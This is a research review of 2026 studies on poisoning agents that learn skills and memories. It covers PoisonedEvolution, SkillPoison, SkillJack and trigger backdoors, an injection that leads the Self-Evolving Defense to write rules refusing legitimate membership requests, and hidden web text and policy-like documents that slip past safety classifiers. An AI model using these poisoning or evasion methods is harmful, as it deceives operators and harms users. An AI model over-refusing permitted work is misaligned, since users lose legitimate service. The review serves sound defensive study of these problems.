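In one of their own experiments, lessons from successes did not carry over. With a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding these lessons to a human-written spreadsheet skill raised the score on spreadsheet tasks by 18 points but lowered accuracy on a separate set of questions about tables by 10.35 points. Adding lessons from both successes and failures improved the two scores.

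### Getting credit for the outcome

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, studied what happens when some contributors to the pool are hostile. Their attacker can read the current skill and contribute a few records, but cannot see other people's records, change the evolver or edit the skill. They describe one round of learning as

$$S_{t+1} = S_t \oplus E(F(T_t), S_t)$$

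where $T_t$ is the pool of records, $F$ filters it, $E$ is the evolver, and $\oplus$ applies the evolver's changes to the existing skills $S_t$.

PoisonedEvolution requires three conditions. The attacker's records must pass the filter and reach the evolver (inclusion). The evolver must attribute the outcome to the attacker's chosen behaviour and treat that behaviour as a reusable lesson (attribution). The behaviour must then survive summarising and merging and appear in the finished skill (realisation).

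Chen and colleagues consider attribution the distinctive obstacle for an attacker. An attacker can easily add records to a system that accepts them from any user, but each record contains many steps, and the evolver must identify which ones mattered. It will probably discard a step with no link to the result as a detour. The attacker's records therefore present the behaviour as the reason a task succeeded, or its absence as the reason a task failed. In one comparison, the behaviour reached the skill in 8 of 25 trials when it appeared at a single point in the evidence, in 11 of 25 when it was scattered across records, and in all 25 when the records linked it to the outcome.

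Unlike the refund record, these records are not valid in context. The behaviours are harmful in themselves, and the claimed link to the outcome is false, so a good enough content check could reject them. The study is still relevant to honest mistakes, because "refunds need no receipt" also becomes a skill only if the evolver attributes a quick, successful refund to skipping the receipt check.

### Three records out of thirty

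Chen and colleagues tested four kinds of harmful behaviour, with three attacker records in each batch of 30. They used harmless stand-ins, such as an inactive web address, and never carried out the instructions. A trial counted as a success if the new text in the skill expressed the behaviour, so the success rates measure how often skills adopted it.

| Behaviour | SkillClaw | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
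| Sending data to an outsider | 137 of 150 | 101 of 150 |
| Deleting source files | 139 of 150 | 124 of 150 |
| Changing where software comes from | 124 of 150 | 116 of 150 |
| Disabling safety checks | 146 of 150 | 28 of 150 |
| All four | 546 of 600 (91.0%) | 369 of 600 (61.5%) |

Disabling safety checks was the easiest behaviour to plant in SkillClaw and by far the hardest in Trace2Skill. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the type of record. All 30 records in each Trace2Skill batch were failures, so the model searched for missing steps that would have rescued the task. Switching to a different software source can look like such a step, but disabling a safety check seldom does. How easily a behaviour could be planted therefore depended on how well it matched what the system was searching for, as well as on how harmful it was.

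A single record succeeded much less often than two or three. In a batch of 30, one record succeeded in 5 of 25 trials, two in 21 and three in all 25. In a batch of 100, three records still succeeded in 22 of 25 trials, while a single record failed in all five attempts. The exact numbers may not hold for every evolver, because results varied widely between models. In the main SkillClaw test, GPT-5.4 adopted the behaviour in 70 of 100 trials and two other models did so in all 100.

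Obsessive Experience Poisoning needed a far larger share of the batch. A likely reason for the difference is that these evolvers look for recurring patterns, and three matching records out of 100 can already look like one. Adding more ordinary records therefore protects less than one might expect.

### The missing checks and the source-diversity gate

Chen and colleagues obtained the 91 per cent figure for SkillClaw with two optional checks switched off, one that judges the quality of each session and one that tests a new skill before publication. They point out that neither check assesses whether a source is trustworthy. But Ma and colleagues, who designed SkillClaw, call validation a critical part of their experimental design, so the figure is for SkillClaw without a safeguard they relied on.

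Nobody has measured the rate with the overnight test switched on. The test accepts only improvements, so a skill that gained only a harmful instruction should fail, but the other 27 records in the batch are honest and might improve the skill enough for it to pass with the harmful instruction included. The test compares task success and stability, so it could miss an agent that finishes a spreadsheet correctly but also sends a copy to an outsider.

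Chen and colleagues found that an agent with a poisoned skill solved 20 per cent of 100 spreadsheet tasks, compared with 18 per cent for an agent with no skill, so the skill was still of some use. This result does not show how the skill would perform against its previous version, which is the comparison SkillClaw makes.

Chen and colleagues also tested a gate that screens lessons before they enter the skill. It requires support from at least three users and three clusters of similar records. It rejects a lesson if one source supplies most of the support, and it penalises records with very similar wording. The gate blocked all 25 poisoned lessons in the test and accepted the one legitimate lesson, which had support from five varied sessions. One legitimate lesson is too few to estimate how often the gate would block good ones. They also assumed that the system had already grouped the evidence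 correctly, and warn that several coordinated accounts could imitate independent users.

The gate would not stop the shop's mistake. Many unrelated customers ask for refunds in their own words, so the bad rule has plenty of independent support, but they all ask during the outage, which is the one circumstance that matters. The same gate could block a useful fix that only one expert user had discovered.

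Some evidence supports checking task records before extracting skills from them, because a finished skill can look safer than its sources. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) disguised harmful actions as routine work in task records and had a system called SkillX turn the records into skills. A language model flagged 98.5 per cent of the records as malicious but only 11.4 per cent of the skills. The two figures are not fully comparable, because 65 records produced 264 skills and some of those may contain only harmless parts of the task. The skills had triggered violations on ten test tasks, and they still did so on eight of them after the researchers deleted the original records. A system therefore needs to track which records each skill came from.

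### How a skill loses its scope condition

SkillPoison, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, is closer to the refund case because the behaviour is correct in every record. The attacker wants the finished skill $\hat{s}_A$ to satisfy

$$p^* \in \text{Beh}(\hat{s}_A) \quad \text{and} \quad \widehat{\Gamma}_{\hat{s}_A}(p^*) \setminus \Gamma^* \neq \varnothing$$

Here $p^*$ is the chosen behaviour and $\text{Beh}(\hat{s}_A)$ is the set of behaviours in the skill. $\Gamma^*$ is the set of situations where the behaviour is valid, and $\widehat{\Gamma}_{\hat{s}_A}(p^*)$ is the set where the skill makes the agent use it. The first part means that the skill retains the behaviour. The second means that the agent uses it in at least one situation where it is not valid. This condition is easy to meet, since many useful rules of thumb have exceptions, so the formula describes only the type of failure,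 and the experiments measure its severity.

One of their examples involves pandas, a Python library for working with tables. When a program selects some rows from a table, those rows keep their original labels. Some tasks call for new labels that count up from zero, and others need the old ones. The system had only records of tasks where renumbering was right, and from them it wrote a skill with the instruction to renumber the rows after any filtering, grouping or selection. On a later task that needed the original labels, the agent's program ran without an error but returned the wrong table.

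Each of those records can pass a check on its result, because renumbering was correct each time. But the condition "only if the task calls for new labels" holds in all of them, so without a contrasting case, the system has no evidence that the condition matters. The attacker also uses different categories of task, which makes renumbering stand out as what the successes have in common.

The instructions for building skills can add to the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested Trace2Skill and another system, AutoSkill, which extracts skills from experience and retrieves the relevant ones for each new task. AutoSkill instructs the model to remove details specific to one case and keep what will generalise. This is sensible for names and dates, but the model may mistake a scope condition for a case-specific detail and remove it too.

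### What the 95.71 per cent measures

Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests on DeepSeek V4-Flash, with skills built from 15 verified successes. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (HANS), judging whether two sentences mean the same thing (PAWS), and writing data-analysis code (DS1000). For PAWS, the misleading rule was that two sentences with the same content words have the same meaning. The table gives percentages, and its last column gives results for a version of PoisonedEvolution that the researchers adapted to plant the same behaviours.

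| System and task | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, SkillPoison | Attack success, SkillPoison | Attack success, PoisonedEvolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSkill, HANS | 94.00 | 24.00 | 73.68 | 42.11 |
| AutoSkill, PAWS | 80.00 | 57.62 | 17.86 | 13.44 |
| AutoSkill, DS1000 | 53.57 | 44.05 | 30.56 | 7.10 |
| Trace2Skill, HANS | 92.00 | 13.00 | 71.05 | 50.53 |
| Trace2Skill, PAWS | 78.57 | 3.81 | 95.71 | 93.55 |
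| Trace2Skill, DS1000 | 53.57 | 35.95 | 36.64 | 10.71 |

The 95.71 per cent attack success rate in the paper's abstract is the highest of these six results. The rate depends heavily on the model. For the same task and system, it was 24.12 per cent with Qwen V3.8 Flash and 17.24 per cent with GPT-5.5.

The choice of test questions makes the damage look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Guessing between the two possible answers on PAWS would score about 50 per cent, so an accuracy of 3.81 per cent means the rule must give the wrong answer on nearly all the test pairs. The HANS test likewise used cases where the shortcut misleads. These results show how the agent handles exceptions to its rule, but not how often it would meet them.

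The large gap between the two systems on PAWS probably comes from retrieval. Trace2Skill's skill was in the model's input for every question, whereas AutoSkill had to retrieve its skill first. Under attack, stored skills influenced 99.52 per cent of answers with Trace2Skill but 44.29 per cent with AutoSkill. This measure, which Zhang and colleagues call "adoption", counts any influence from a learned skill. It was 98.57 per cent for Trace2Skill on PAWS even without an attack, so it is weak evidence of whether the attacker's rule was stored.

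Some of the reported attack success rates are also inconsistent with the accuracies beside them. The paper defines the rate as the share of previously correct answers that turn wrong in the targeted way. With Qwen V3.8 Flash and AutoSkill on HANS, the agent answered 85 per cent of questions correctly before the attack and got 63 per cent wrong after it. At most 63/85, or 74 per cent, of its correct answers can have turned wrong, but the paper gives a rate of 84 per cent. The main results contain a similar error for an adapted version of MemoryGraft. The 95.71 per cent figure is arithmetically possible, but because of these errors the accuracy figures are safer to rely on.

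### Selected successes, with and without notes

The attacker in SkillPoison chooses the records and also adds notes to them. Besides the note on what would have happened without the behaviour, each record has notes on why the behaviour was suitable and how it contributed to success. The notes concern only the task at hand and contain no general rule. They help the system with what PoisonedEvolution calls attribution by identifying which step deserves the credit.

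Zhang and colleagues removed the notes but kept the same selection of successful tasks. With AutoSkill, accuracy on HANS rose from 24 to 96 per cent, slightly above its level without an attack. Accuracy on PAWS rose from 57.62 to 90.48 per cent, also above its level without an attack. Keeping the notes but removing the arrangement across task categories had almost the same effect. On these two tasks, a biased selection of true successes did not visibly lower accuracy by itself.

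On DS1000, by contrast, accuracy without the notes was 45.24 per cent, barely higher than under the full attack and 8.33 points below the unattacked agent. Selection alone may have caused that loss. However, the percentages imply a test of 84 problems, so the difference is only seven problems, too few to be sure.

On PAWS with Trace2Skill, the attack success rate also rose with the number of records, from 23.50 per cent with five to 73.50 per cent with ten and 95.71 per cent with fifteen. In each case the skill appears to have come entirely from records the attacker had chosen. Zhang and colleagues did not mix in ordinary records, which would have supplied the missing contrast.

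The paper reports no test of a defence either. Its abstract states that the records pass "lexical inspection", but the paper reports no experiment on this. The records did pass verification that each task succeeded, but that verification was not designed to detect an over-broad lesson.

### Why did Trace2Skill reject PoisonedEvolution?

Before testing their own attack, Zhang and colleagues tried PoisonedEvolution nine times each on Trace2Skill and AutoSkill. It never produced a complete target behaviour, and Trace2Skill rejected all nine attempts. Chen and colleagues had reported success in 369 of 600 trials on Trace2Skill.

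Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the nine failures in a row. If each attempt had an independent 61.5 per cent chance of success, all nine would fail in about one of every 5,400 sets of nine attempts. But the chance of success was only 18.7 per cent for the hardest behaviour, disabling safety checks, and at that rate all nine would fail about 15 per cent of the time. The choice of behaviour could therefore matter a great deal, but Zhang and colleagues do not specify which behaviours they used in these early trials.

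In their main results, the adapted PoisonedEvolution reached 93.55 per cent on PAWS with Trace2Skill, which had earlier rejected it nine times out of nine. The attacker's behaviour in the adapted version was the harmless-looking rule about content words. The early rejections were on safety grounds, so Trace2Skill's model probably refused openly harmful behaviour and accepted behaviour that looked like ordinary advice. Chen and colleagues used inactive addresses and temporary folders as stand-ins, which may also have looked less dangerous than whatever Zhang and colleagues tried.

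Two other studies fit this reading. In SkillJack, Ying and colleagues gave Anything2Skill two sets of 65 records with similar harmful actions. The system turned 27 records into skills from the set that presented the actions as routine work, but none from the set with openly malicious wording. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) planted a rule in Trace2Skill for the agent to add an identifier to its work whenever a trigger appeared. The rule looked like office routine, and it worked in 46.7 to 70.6 per cent of triggered tasks on average, depending on the model.

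Other differences could have contributed. Chen and colleagues used only failed tasks on Trace2Skill, which handles failures and successes separately. The adapted version used ten records of success and five of failure, while the mix in the early trials is unknown. The models also differed, and changing the model had already shifted the results on SkillClaw by up to 30 points. The definition of success matters less here, because a rejected record leaves nothing in the skill under any definition. Zhang and colleagues required the complete behaviour, which could explain some failures on AutoSkill.

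An experiment on Trace2Skill could settle the question by keeping the model and tasks the same and varying only how harmful the planted behaviour looks. Until someone runs it, the 61.5 per cent is best read as a result for the particular behaviours and models tested, not as a general failure rate for Trace2Skill.

### What each attacker controls

The attacks also assume very different kinds of access.

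| Attack | What the attacker supplies | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEvolution | Three altered records in a batch of 30 | Harmful text appears in the skill |
| SkillPoison | The choice of all 15 records, with notes on each | A correct answer turns wrong in the targeted way |
| SkillJack | Harmful records that enter the agent's collection | The agent selects a skill that a checker considers harmful |
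| Luo and colleagues' attack | Requests to the agent | The agent completes the task and adds the planted action |

SkillPoison's attacker cannot alter what happened in a task or whether it succeeded, but can choose which successes a system learns from and attach explanations to them. An ordinary customer can't do this. The attacker needs a role like that of an employee who prepares the training examples, or an outside supplier whose collection the system accepts.

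PoisonedEvolution needs less access, though more than its description of the attacker as an ordinary contributor suggests. Its experiments inserted finished records directly into the batch. A real user would have to get the agent to produce them through conversation, which the experiments did not include.

Luo and colleagues did include it. Their attacker only sends requests and does not choose which records the system uses, although half of the 40 records in the main tests came from requests with the trigger. On another system, SkillOpt, the attack still succeeded 39.4 per cent of the time when five of the 40 records came from such requests. Replacing the underlying model with a version trained for safety screening lowered the success rate by 10.6 points for a smaller model and raised it by 3.9 points for a larger one. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) assumes yet another kind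 of attacker, who adds tasks to the set the system learns from and can try out candidate tasks beforehand.

These differences affect which permissions are worth restricting. Barring outsiders from choosing records or attaching notes removes the access SkillPoison needs, but Luo and colleagues' attack requires neither permission. The restriction also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. A conscientious employee might choose the clearest successes for the agent to learn from and note why each one worked, which gives the agent much the same input as SkillPoison's attacker does.

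## A security defence that learns to refuse legitimate requests

PoisonedEvolution and SkillPoison mislead agents that learn how to do their work. Some agents also learn to protect themselves. When an attack succeeds, a defence writes a security rule against it, and the agent follows that rule from then on. In a preprint dated November 2026, Noor and Jiang show that a single successful attack can leave such an agent refusing ordinary requests from its users. The defence correctly identifies the attack as harmful but writes a rule that is too broad.

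### How Self-Evolving Defense writes its rules

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, describe the system that Noor and Jiang attacked. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) protects an agent without retraining its model. After each task, a language model acting as a judge reads everything the agent did and decides whether it caused harm. If it did not, SED stores nothing. If it did, SED saves a record, and a model called the synthesizer writes up to three rules of the form

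$$p = (n, d, \sigma, D, R, h)$$

Here $n$ is the rule's name, $d$ describes the weakness, $\sigma$ is the scope condition, $D$ lists the signs to look for, $R$ lists the responses, and $h$ describes how the harm happened. Before each later task, SED selects up to three rules that match the request and adds them to the agent's instructions as mandatory security rules.

SED also arranges its rules in a tree. When a new rule resembles existing ones, a model can write a more general parent rule that covers them all, and SED retrieves the parent together with the specific rule. The parent can catch variants of an attack that no specific rule covers, but the model could drop a scope condition when writing it.

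To avoid broad rules, Le and colleagues instruct the synthesizer to target one particular weakness rather than a whole category. If the attack came from outside content, the rule should tell the agent to ignore the hidden instruction and carry on with the user's task. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SED cut the success rate of prompt injections on the AgentDojo benchmark from 49.0 to 0.42 per cent. The agent completed 89.69 per cent of ordinary tasks both with and without SED.

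### From one attack to a ban on adding members

*AgentDojo* (2024) describes a benchmark of 97 user tasks in simulated workplaces, 21 of them in a copy of the team-chat service Slack. The attacks appear where outside content naturally would, such as in emails and files. Fixed programs then inspect the simulated workplace to see whether the task or the attack succeeded, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains.

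In content that the agent reads during a Slack task, Noor and Jiang hid an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel, which the user never requested. If the agent obeys, it does real harm, and the judge is right to flag it.

The lesson the defence should learn from an attack depends on where the request came from. A request to change a channel's membership is legitimate if it comes from an authorised user and suspect if it comes from a web page, although the agent takes the same action in both cases. SED does not store harmless episodes, so the synthesizer receives the attack without any example of a user properly adding a colleague. It can then write a rule that treats adding members as always unsafe. A similar lack of contrasting cases produced SkillPoison's over-broad instruction to renumber table rows. Here the attacker doesn't need to invent a disaster, as in Obsessive Experience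 Poisoning, because the harm actually happened.

### Ten runs with one poisoned episode

The protected agent in the main experiment ran on Nemotron-Lightning-3.5, a model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge and synthesizer ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Noor and Jiang compared SED after the membership attack with a clean version that had learned from one ordinary injection of another kind. Both versions had some security memory, so the comparison isolates the effect of the membership attack.

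They ran each condition ten times, freezing the memory before each evaluation. Each run included five legitimate requests to add or invite people and four unrelated Slack tasks.

| Measure | Clean SED | Poisoned SED |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate membership tasks completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Runs with at least one refusal | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unrelated tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

With poisoned SED, the original injection also stopped working, succeeding in 0 of 60 trials. Without any security memory, the agent obeyed it in all six tasks where Noor and Jiang planted it.

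The result of 18 out of 50 is less precise than the sample size suggests, because the five membership tasks in each run share one memory and tend to fail together. In a second batch of ten runs, the agent completed 52 per cent of these tasks, compared with 36 per cent in the first. The agent refused some requests in every poisoned run of both batches, which is stronger evidence than either percentage.

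One poisoned episode was enough, and further ones did not make the rule broader. As the agent handled more harmless tasks, its success on membership requests recovered to roughly 60 to 65 per cent. But the rule stayed in memory, and requests to add several people at once remained affected. SED leaves its memory unchanged when the judge finds no harm in an episode, so wrongly refusing a user does not lead it to revise the rule.

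### Full marks for refusing too much

A ban on adding members also blocks an injected instruction to add a member, so 0 of 60 attacks would succeed under either the over-broad rule or the correct one. Poisoned SED would therefore get a perfect score on a test that counted only blocked attacks, as would an agent that refused everything.

Le and colleagues recognise this danger and state SED's goal with a limit on lost usefulness. In simplified form, the goal is

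$$\text{minimise } H \quad \text{while keeping} \quad C \ge (1-\delta)\,C_0$$

Here $H$ is the share of episodes in which the agent causes harm. $C$ is the share of requests it completes, counted over the episodes where the system can check completion. $C_0$ is the completion rate of the undefended agent when nobody attacks it, and $\delta$ is the share of that rate the operator is willing to lose.

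The limit rules out an agent that refuses everything, but as an average it can hide a failure concentrated in one kind of task. Suppose an agent could otherwise complete all 97 AgentDojo tasks, and the poisoned rule affected only the five membership tasks. If the agent completed 36 per cent of those five, it would lose 3.2 tasks on average, or 3.3 per cent of the total. An operator who tolerated a 5 per cent loss would accept this defence, although it refuses most requests to add a colleague. A separate score for legitimate tasks that resemble the attack would reveal the problem.

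### Membrane's matched examples

Noor and Jiang took their first remedy from another defence, *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which stores each security lesson as two conditions, one for blocking a harmful request and one for allowing a harmless request that resembles it. For example, an entry might block requests for weapons details framed as fiction or research but allow discussion of defensive safety protocols.

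Membrane writes these entries from pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless. If it lets the harmful request through or refuses the harmless one, a model can create, revise or delete an entry. Membrane therefore learns from both kinds of mistake, whereas SED learns only from harm.

Choi and colleagues tested the paired conditions on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks with harmless counterparts. The conditions prevented many unnecessary refusals but let some additional attacks through. Removing the conditions raised false refusals from 6.3 to 20.5 per cent and lowered attack success from 25.9 to 19.4 per cent.

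Poisoning the learning process also increases Membrane's false refusals more than it weakens its security. When Choi and colleagues presented harmless requests as harmful, at a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, false refusals rose from 10.8 to 15.4 per cent. In a separate test with harmful requests presented as harmless, attack success rose only from 2.1 to 2.5 per cent.

AgentHarm includes the pairs, but Choi and colleagues had a model write them for HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and then rated a sample of 100 themselves. They did not generate harmless counterparts while the system was in use, and leave that to future work. Noor and Jiang chose one matching benign example by hand and gave it to SED's synthesizer along with the attack record. In the shop, this would mean showing the reflecting model an ordinary refund next to the one from the outage.

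### The broadness-check gate

Their second remedy generates its own examples and tests each rule before SED saves it. This broadness-check gate has four steps.

1. **Generate.** A model writes eight legitimate requests for the same kind of action as the attack. They include adding one person, adding several, and inviting insiders and outsiders. The model sees the proposed rule and the attack but not the evaluation tasks.
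2. **Test.** A fixed check looks for rules that react to actions such as adding or inviting without a condition about where the request came from. A language model also judges whether the rule would block the eight requests. If either check finds a problem, the gate treats the rule as too broad.
3. **Narrow.** The gate returns a broad rule to the synthesizer with instructions to add an exception for legitimate requests and keep the protection against the attack. It then tests the new version. It allows two attempts.
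4. **Accept or log.** The gate accepts a version that still detects the original attack and is no longer too broad. If neither attempt produces one, it keeps the narrowest version that detects the attack and logs the case.

The gate checks whether a rule is too broad, but if attempts to narrow it fail, the rule still goes into use. This favours security over usefulness, because the rule blocks legitimate requests until someone acts on the log.

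Across ten poisoned runs, the synthesizer proposed 25 rules. Fifteen already had a suitable condition about the source of the request. The other ten, an average of one per run, were too broad, and the gate narrowed nine of them.

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes a simpler defence that also learns from attacks. It instructs the model that writes a rule to check whether the rule would match a harmless task and, if so, to narrow it. This depends on the model detecting when its own rule is too broad, and SED's similar instruction to be specific did not prevent broad rules.

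The gate may also miss some broad rules in SED. It checks what the synthesizer writes, but Noor and Jiang do not describe a check on the more general parent rules that SED may write afterwards.

### How much the remedies recovered

Noor and Jiang tested the remedies in the second batch of Nemotron runs, where poisoned SED completed 52 per cent of legitimate membership tasks. They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

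| Condition | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned SED | 52% | 44% |
| With a matched benign example | 82% | 72% |
| With the broadness-check gate | 88% | 60% |

Both remedies helped both models, and the injection never succeeded in 60 trials under any of these conditions. Neither remedy restored the 100 per cent success rate of clean SED.

The gate's lead on Nemotron is three successes in 50 runs, and it comes entirely from requests to add several people at once. The gate succeeded on that task in eight of ten runs, compared with three for the matched example. Judging from the totals, the gate succeeded in 36 of the 40 runs on the other four tasks, and the matched example in 38. The gate's first step is designed to generate requests to add several people, among other kinds. A gate for another type of action would need an equally good list of cases.

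The gpt-oss-120b results are harder to interpret. Noor and Jiang say they scored this model only on the two membership tasks it could reliably complete with clean SED. Ten runs of each task would give percentages in multiples of five, but 44% and 72% are not. They treat these results as a qualitative replication, and the figures do not show which remedy is better.

### Agents that misapply a good rule

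With the gate in place, five of the ten Nemotron runs still fell short of full success on legitimate tasks. Only one rule was still too broad after narrowing, and it could affect only one run because each run had its own memory. At least four of the five runs therefore fell short even though the gate had found no remaining problem with their rules. Noor and Jiang saw cases where the agent refused a legitimate request that closely resembled the attack, even though the rule contained the right exception.

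A likely reason is that the exception is hard for this agent to apply. The agent has to tell a user's request from an instruction in outside content, and the attack had succeeded because the agent failed to do so. Noor and Jiang suggest a similar explanation for gpt-oss-120b, where the gate may have produced precise rules that the agent did not apply correctly. They did not test this explanation.

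The gate cannot detect such errors because it evaluates the rule without running the agent. A fuller check would give the protected agent the new rule and have it carry out the eight legitimate requests. Noor and Jiang recommend checking how a rule changes the agent's behaviour before storing the rule permanently. The fuller check would require eight more agent runs for each proposed rule, and these would have to take place in a simulated workplace because the agent would otherwise add real people to real channels.

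### Newer models and failed attacks

The attack on SED works only if the agent obeys the injection, because otherwise SED has no harmful episode to learn from. Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b each obeyed it in seven of eight Slack trials. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 never did in eight Slack trials and eight banking trials each. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never did in 16 banking trials, but the paper gives no Slack figure for it.

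These models may still be vulnerable, because zero successes in eight trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in three, and the attacker needs only one success. In tests by Le and colleagues, Kimi K3 without a defence followed 26 to 41 per cent of the instructions that attackers had planted in outside content. Those tests used different simulated workplaces and injections, and nobody has reported whether such an injection could start the same chain in SED.

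The study also covers only one defence, and its main experiments involve only one kind of action. The same model served as judge and synthesizer throughout, so a different model might write broad rules more or less often.

Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct attacks on SED, and all of them failed. The synthesizer did not copy hidden instructions into its rules. Extra memories did not stop a useful rule from being retrieved, and related rules did not lead SED to write an unsafe general one. The judge rejected all ten forged reports of harm and caught all three attempts to split a harmful act into innocent-looking steps. These tests are small, but they suggest that SED's judge relies on what the agent did, not on claims in the text it read, which would explain why false evidence failed when a real attack had succeeded.

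### Bad rules from the judge's false alarms

SED can also learn a bad rule when nobody attacks it. In controlled tests, its judge sometimes labelled legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding an internal colleague or summarising a restricted channel for an authorised user. The synthesizer then treats the episode like a real attack and may write a rule against the action. Noor and Jiang call this self-poisoning but did not measure how often it happens.

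Noor and Jiang could observe SED learning to refuse legitimate requests because they used its own judge to decide what to store. According to them, the released AgentDojo evaluation of SED uses the benchmark's security checker instead. That checker tests whether the attack actually succeeded, so using it hides the effect of the judge's false alarms. A deployed system would have no such checker.

Le and colleagues had found similar false alarms on AgentHarm. Some of its harmless tasks involve steps that look harmful on their own, such as paying an investigator through a site on the dark web. The judge flagged them, and the resulting rules blocked similar harmless tasks. The agent scored 66.9 per cent on harmless tasks with no memory, 64.7 per cent with a fixed set of rules learned from attacks, and 63.1 per cent when SED kept learning during the harmless tasks.

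False alarms can also cause trouble when a system applies its rules. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. With an empty memory, the defence refused no more of them than the unprotected model did. After learning rules from four families of attack, it refused 9.6 per cent, because its classifier mistook phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks.

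The broadness-check gate may do little against the judge's false alarms. Its last step requires every accepted rule to detect the original attack. If the judge mistook a user adding a colleague for an attack, a rule that correctly allows the request fails this requirement. After two attempts, the gate would store the narrowest rule that still blocks the user and log the case for review.

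## False memories from web pages, documents and conversations

An agent can observe a task correctly and still store a false fact that misleads it later. Suppose a customer tells a shop's agent that she thinks the returns warehouse has moved to Leeds, but she is mistaken. If the agent stores "the returns warehouse is in Leeds" rather than that the customer said so, a week later it will send another customer's parcel to the wrong city.

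An outsider can make the same remark on purpose. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) call this kind of attack sleeper memory poisoning. The false entry does nothing until a later session retrieves it.

### How a remark becomes a fact

The agent reads the sentence while it is busy with another task, such as answering an email, so it has little reason to check whether the sentence is true. When the task ends, the memory system shortens what the agent read. It keeps the location of the warehouse but drops "a customer said" and "she thinks", which look like padding. In a later session, the agent retrieves the short version alongside addresses that the shop's own staff supplied, and the wording no longer distinguishes them.

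A source check would have needed the memory to include the words "a customer said". The agent might have looked up the address if the memory had included "she thinks". As with the refund rule, content and consistency checks could catch the error only if the right information was available for comparison.

Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, calls the mixing of untrusted data with trusted data "trust laundering". He also says in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that companies often assume that a memory is accurate because it is permanent.

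A source label helps only while it stays attached to the information. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) labelled documents that came from outside a company. They note that when an agent summarises such a document, the system may store the summary as internal work, without the label. They list this as an open gap but do not measure how often it happens, and their experiments do not cover the loss of doubt.

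### A false travel provider

IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration that the security software company Forcepoint published in August 2026. In the demonstration, a travel assistant stores users' preferences and trusted booking instructions between sessions and uses a separate tool to fetch web pages. The attacker's page looks like a genuine advisory about emergency travel bookings but also contains text that human visitors cannot see.

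A web page consists of code that tells the browser what to display. Language models handle this code badly, so another program extracts all the readable text, visible and hidden, and gives the model only the words. The code showed that part of the text was hidden, which is a strong warning sign, but the extraction removed this information before anything was summarised. The assistant stored the hidden text as a trusted fact and recommended the attacker's invented provider when a user later asked for travel advice.

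In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Forcepoint's own account, Faizan stresses that the agent goes on to trust false memories in unrelated tasks. Forcepoint proposes inspecting each memory before it enters trusted storage and giving it a risk score based on several security signals. The system could then reject a high-risk memory, quarantine it, ask the user to confirm it, or mark it as untrusted.

The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works, and IT Pro reports no test of the remedy. Asking the user may not help much, because someone who never saw the hidden text can't easily tell whether the provider is genuine. Marking the memory as untrusted helps only if the mark is kept when the memory is next summarized.

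### A document written like a company policy

Ahad and colleagues studied a false memory with more authority behind it. Their test system used three agents to produce reports for a company. One retrieved data policies, another summarised the company's obligations, and the last wrote the report. All three searched the same store, which held 90 genuine background documents, and each read the three documents that best matched its query. The system saved the agents' outputs to the store after each session.

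The attacker uploads one document through the normal channel. It reads like a compliance policy and leads the agents to put an identifier, such as a customer or patient number, into reports where privacy rules forbid it. Ahad and colleagues tested 70 such documents, 50 for finance and 20 for health records. They measured the effect of each as

$$\text{CDG} = \text{ASR}_{\text{poisoned}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{baseline}}$$

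where the two terms are the shares of outputs containing the identifier with and without the document. Subtracting the baseline matters because some models included identifiers unprompted.

Of the 70 documents, 65 had an effect. The other five had none because the agents included the identifier with or without them. The 65 had an average effect of 0.69 on the main model, gpt-oss-20b, and between 0.51 and 0.64 on four other open models. In 59 of the 65 cases, the main model's written reasoning cited the document as its authority for including the identifier.

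The measured harm depends on how leaks are detected. A literal text search found the identifier in 19.5 per cent of outputs, whereas a language model acting as judge found it in 87.7 per cent. Ahad and colleagues explain that many outputs convey the identifier without using its exact name. A text search would miss a customer number under another heading, but a judge might also count a passage that only discusses customer numbers. The high average effect probably relies on the judge, so the amount of private data that leaked is uncertain.

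### What the four classifiers missed

Four safety classifiers checked each document on upload and on retrieval, and then the final report. Only Granite Guardian and AprielGuard made no detections, although the abstract reports none by any of the four at 510 checkpoints. AprielGuard's developers had trained it on memory poisoning. The table shows what each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | Uploaded documents flagged | Final reports flagged |
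|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 0% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0% | 20% |
| WildGuard | 14.3% | 30% |

Ahad and colleagues count 54 documents that passed all four classifiers at every point. That is slightly too high, because their own table shows that WildGuard flagged 30 per cent of 70 final reports, or 21, which leaves at most 49. Even so, most of the documents passed.

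They attribute this to the policy language. To test the idea, they stripped five documents down to blunt instructions. WildGuard then blocked four of the five, but AprielGuard and Granite Guardian blocked only one each. The policy language therefore can't fully explain why two of the classifiers found nothing. A more likely reason is that putting a customer number in a report breaks only the company's privacy rules and isn't harmful by general standards.

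### Did the investigators blame the model?

Ahad and colleagues are most concerned that, after someone notices the leak, the company will assume its model is faulty and retrain it. The document would stay in the store, so the leak would return. They call this mistake the Misattribution Gap.

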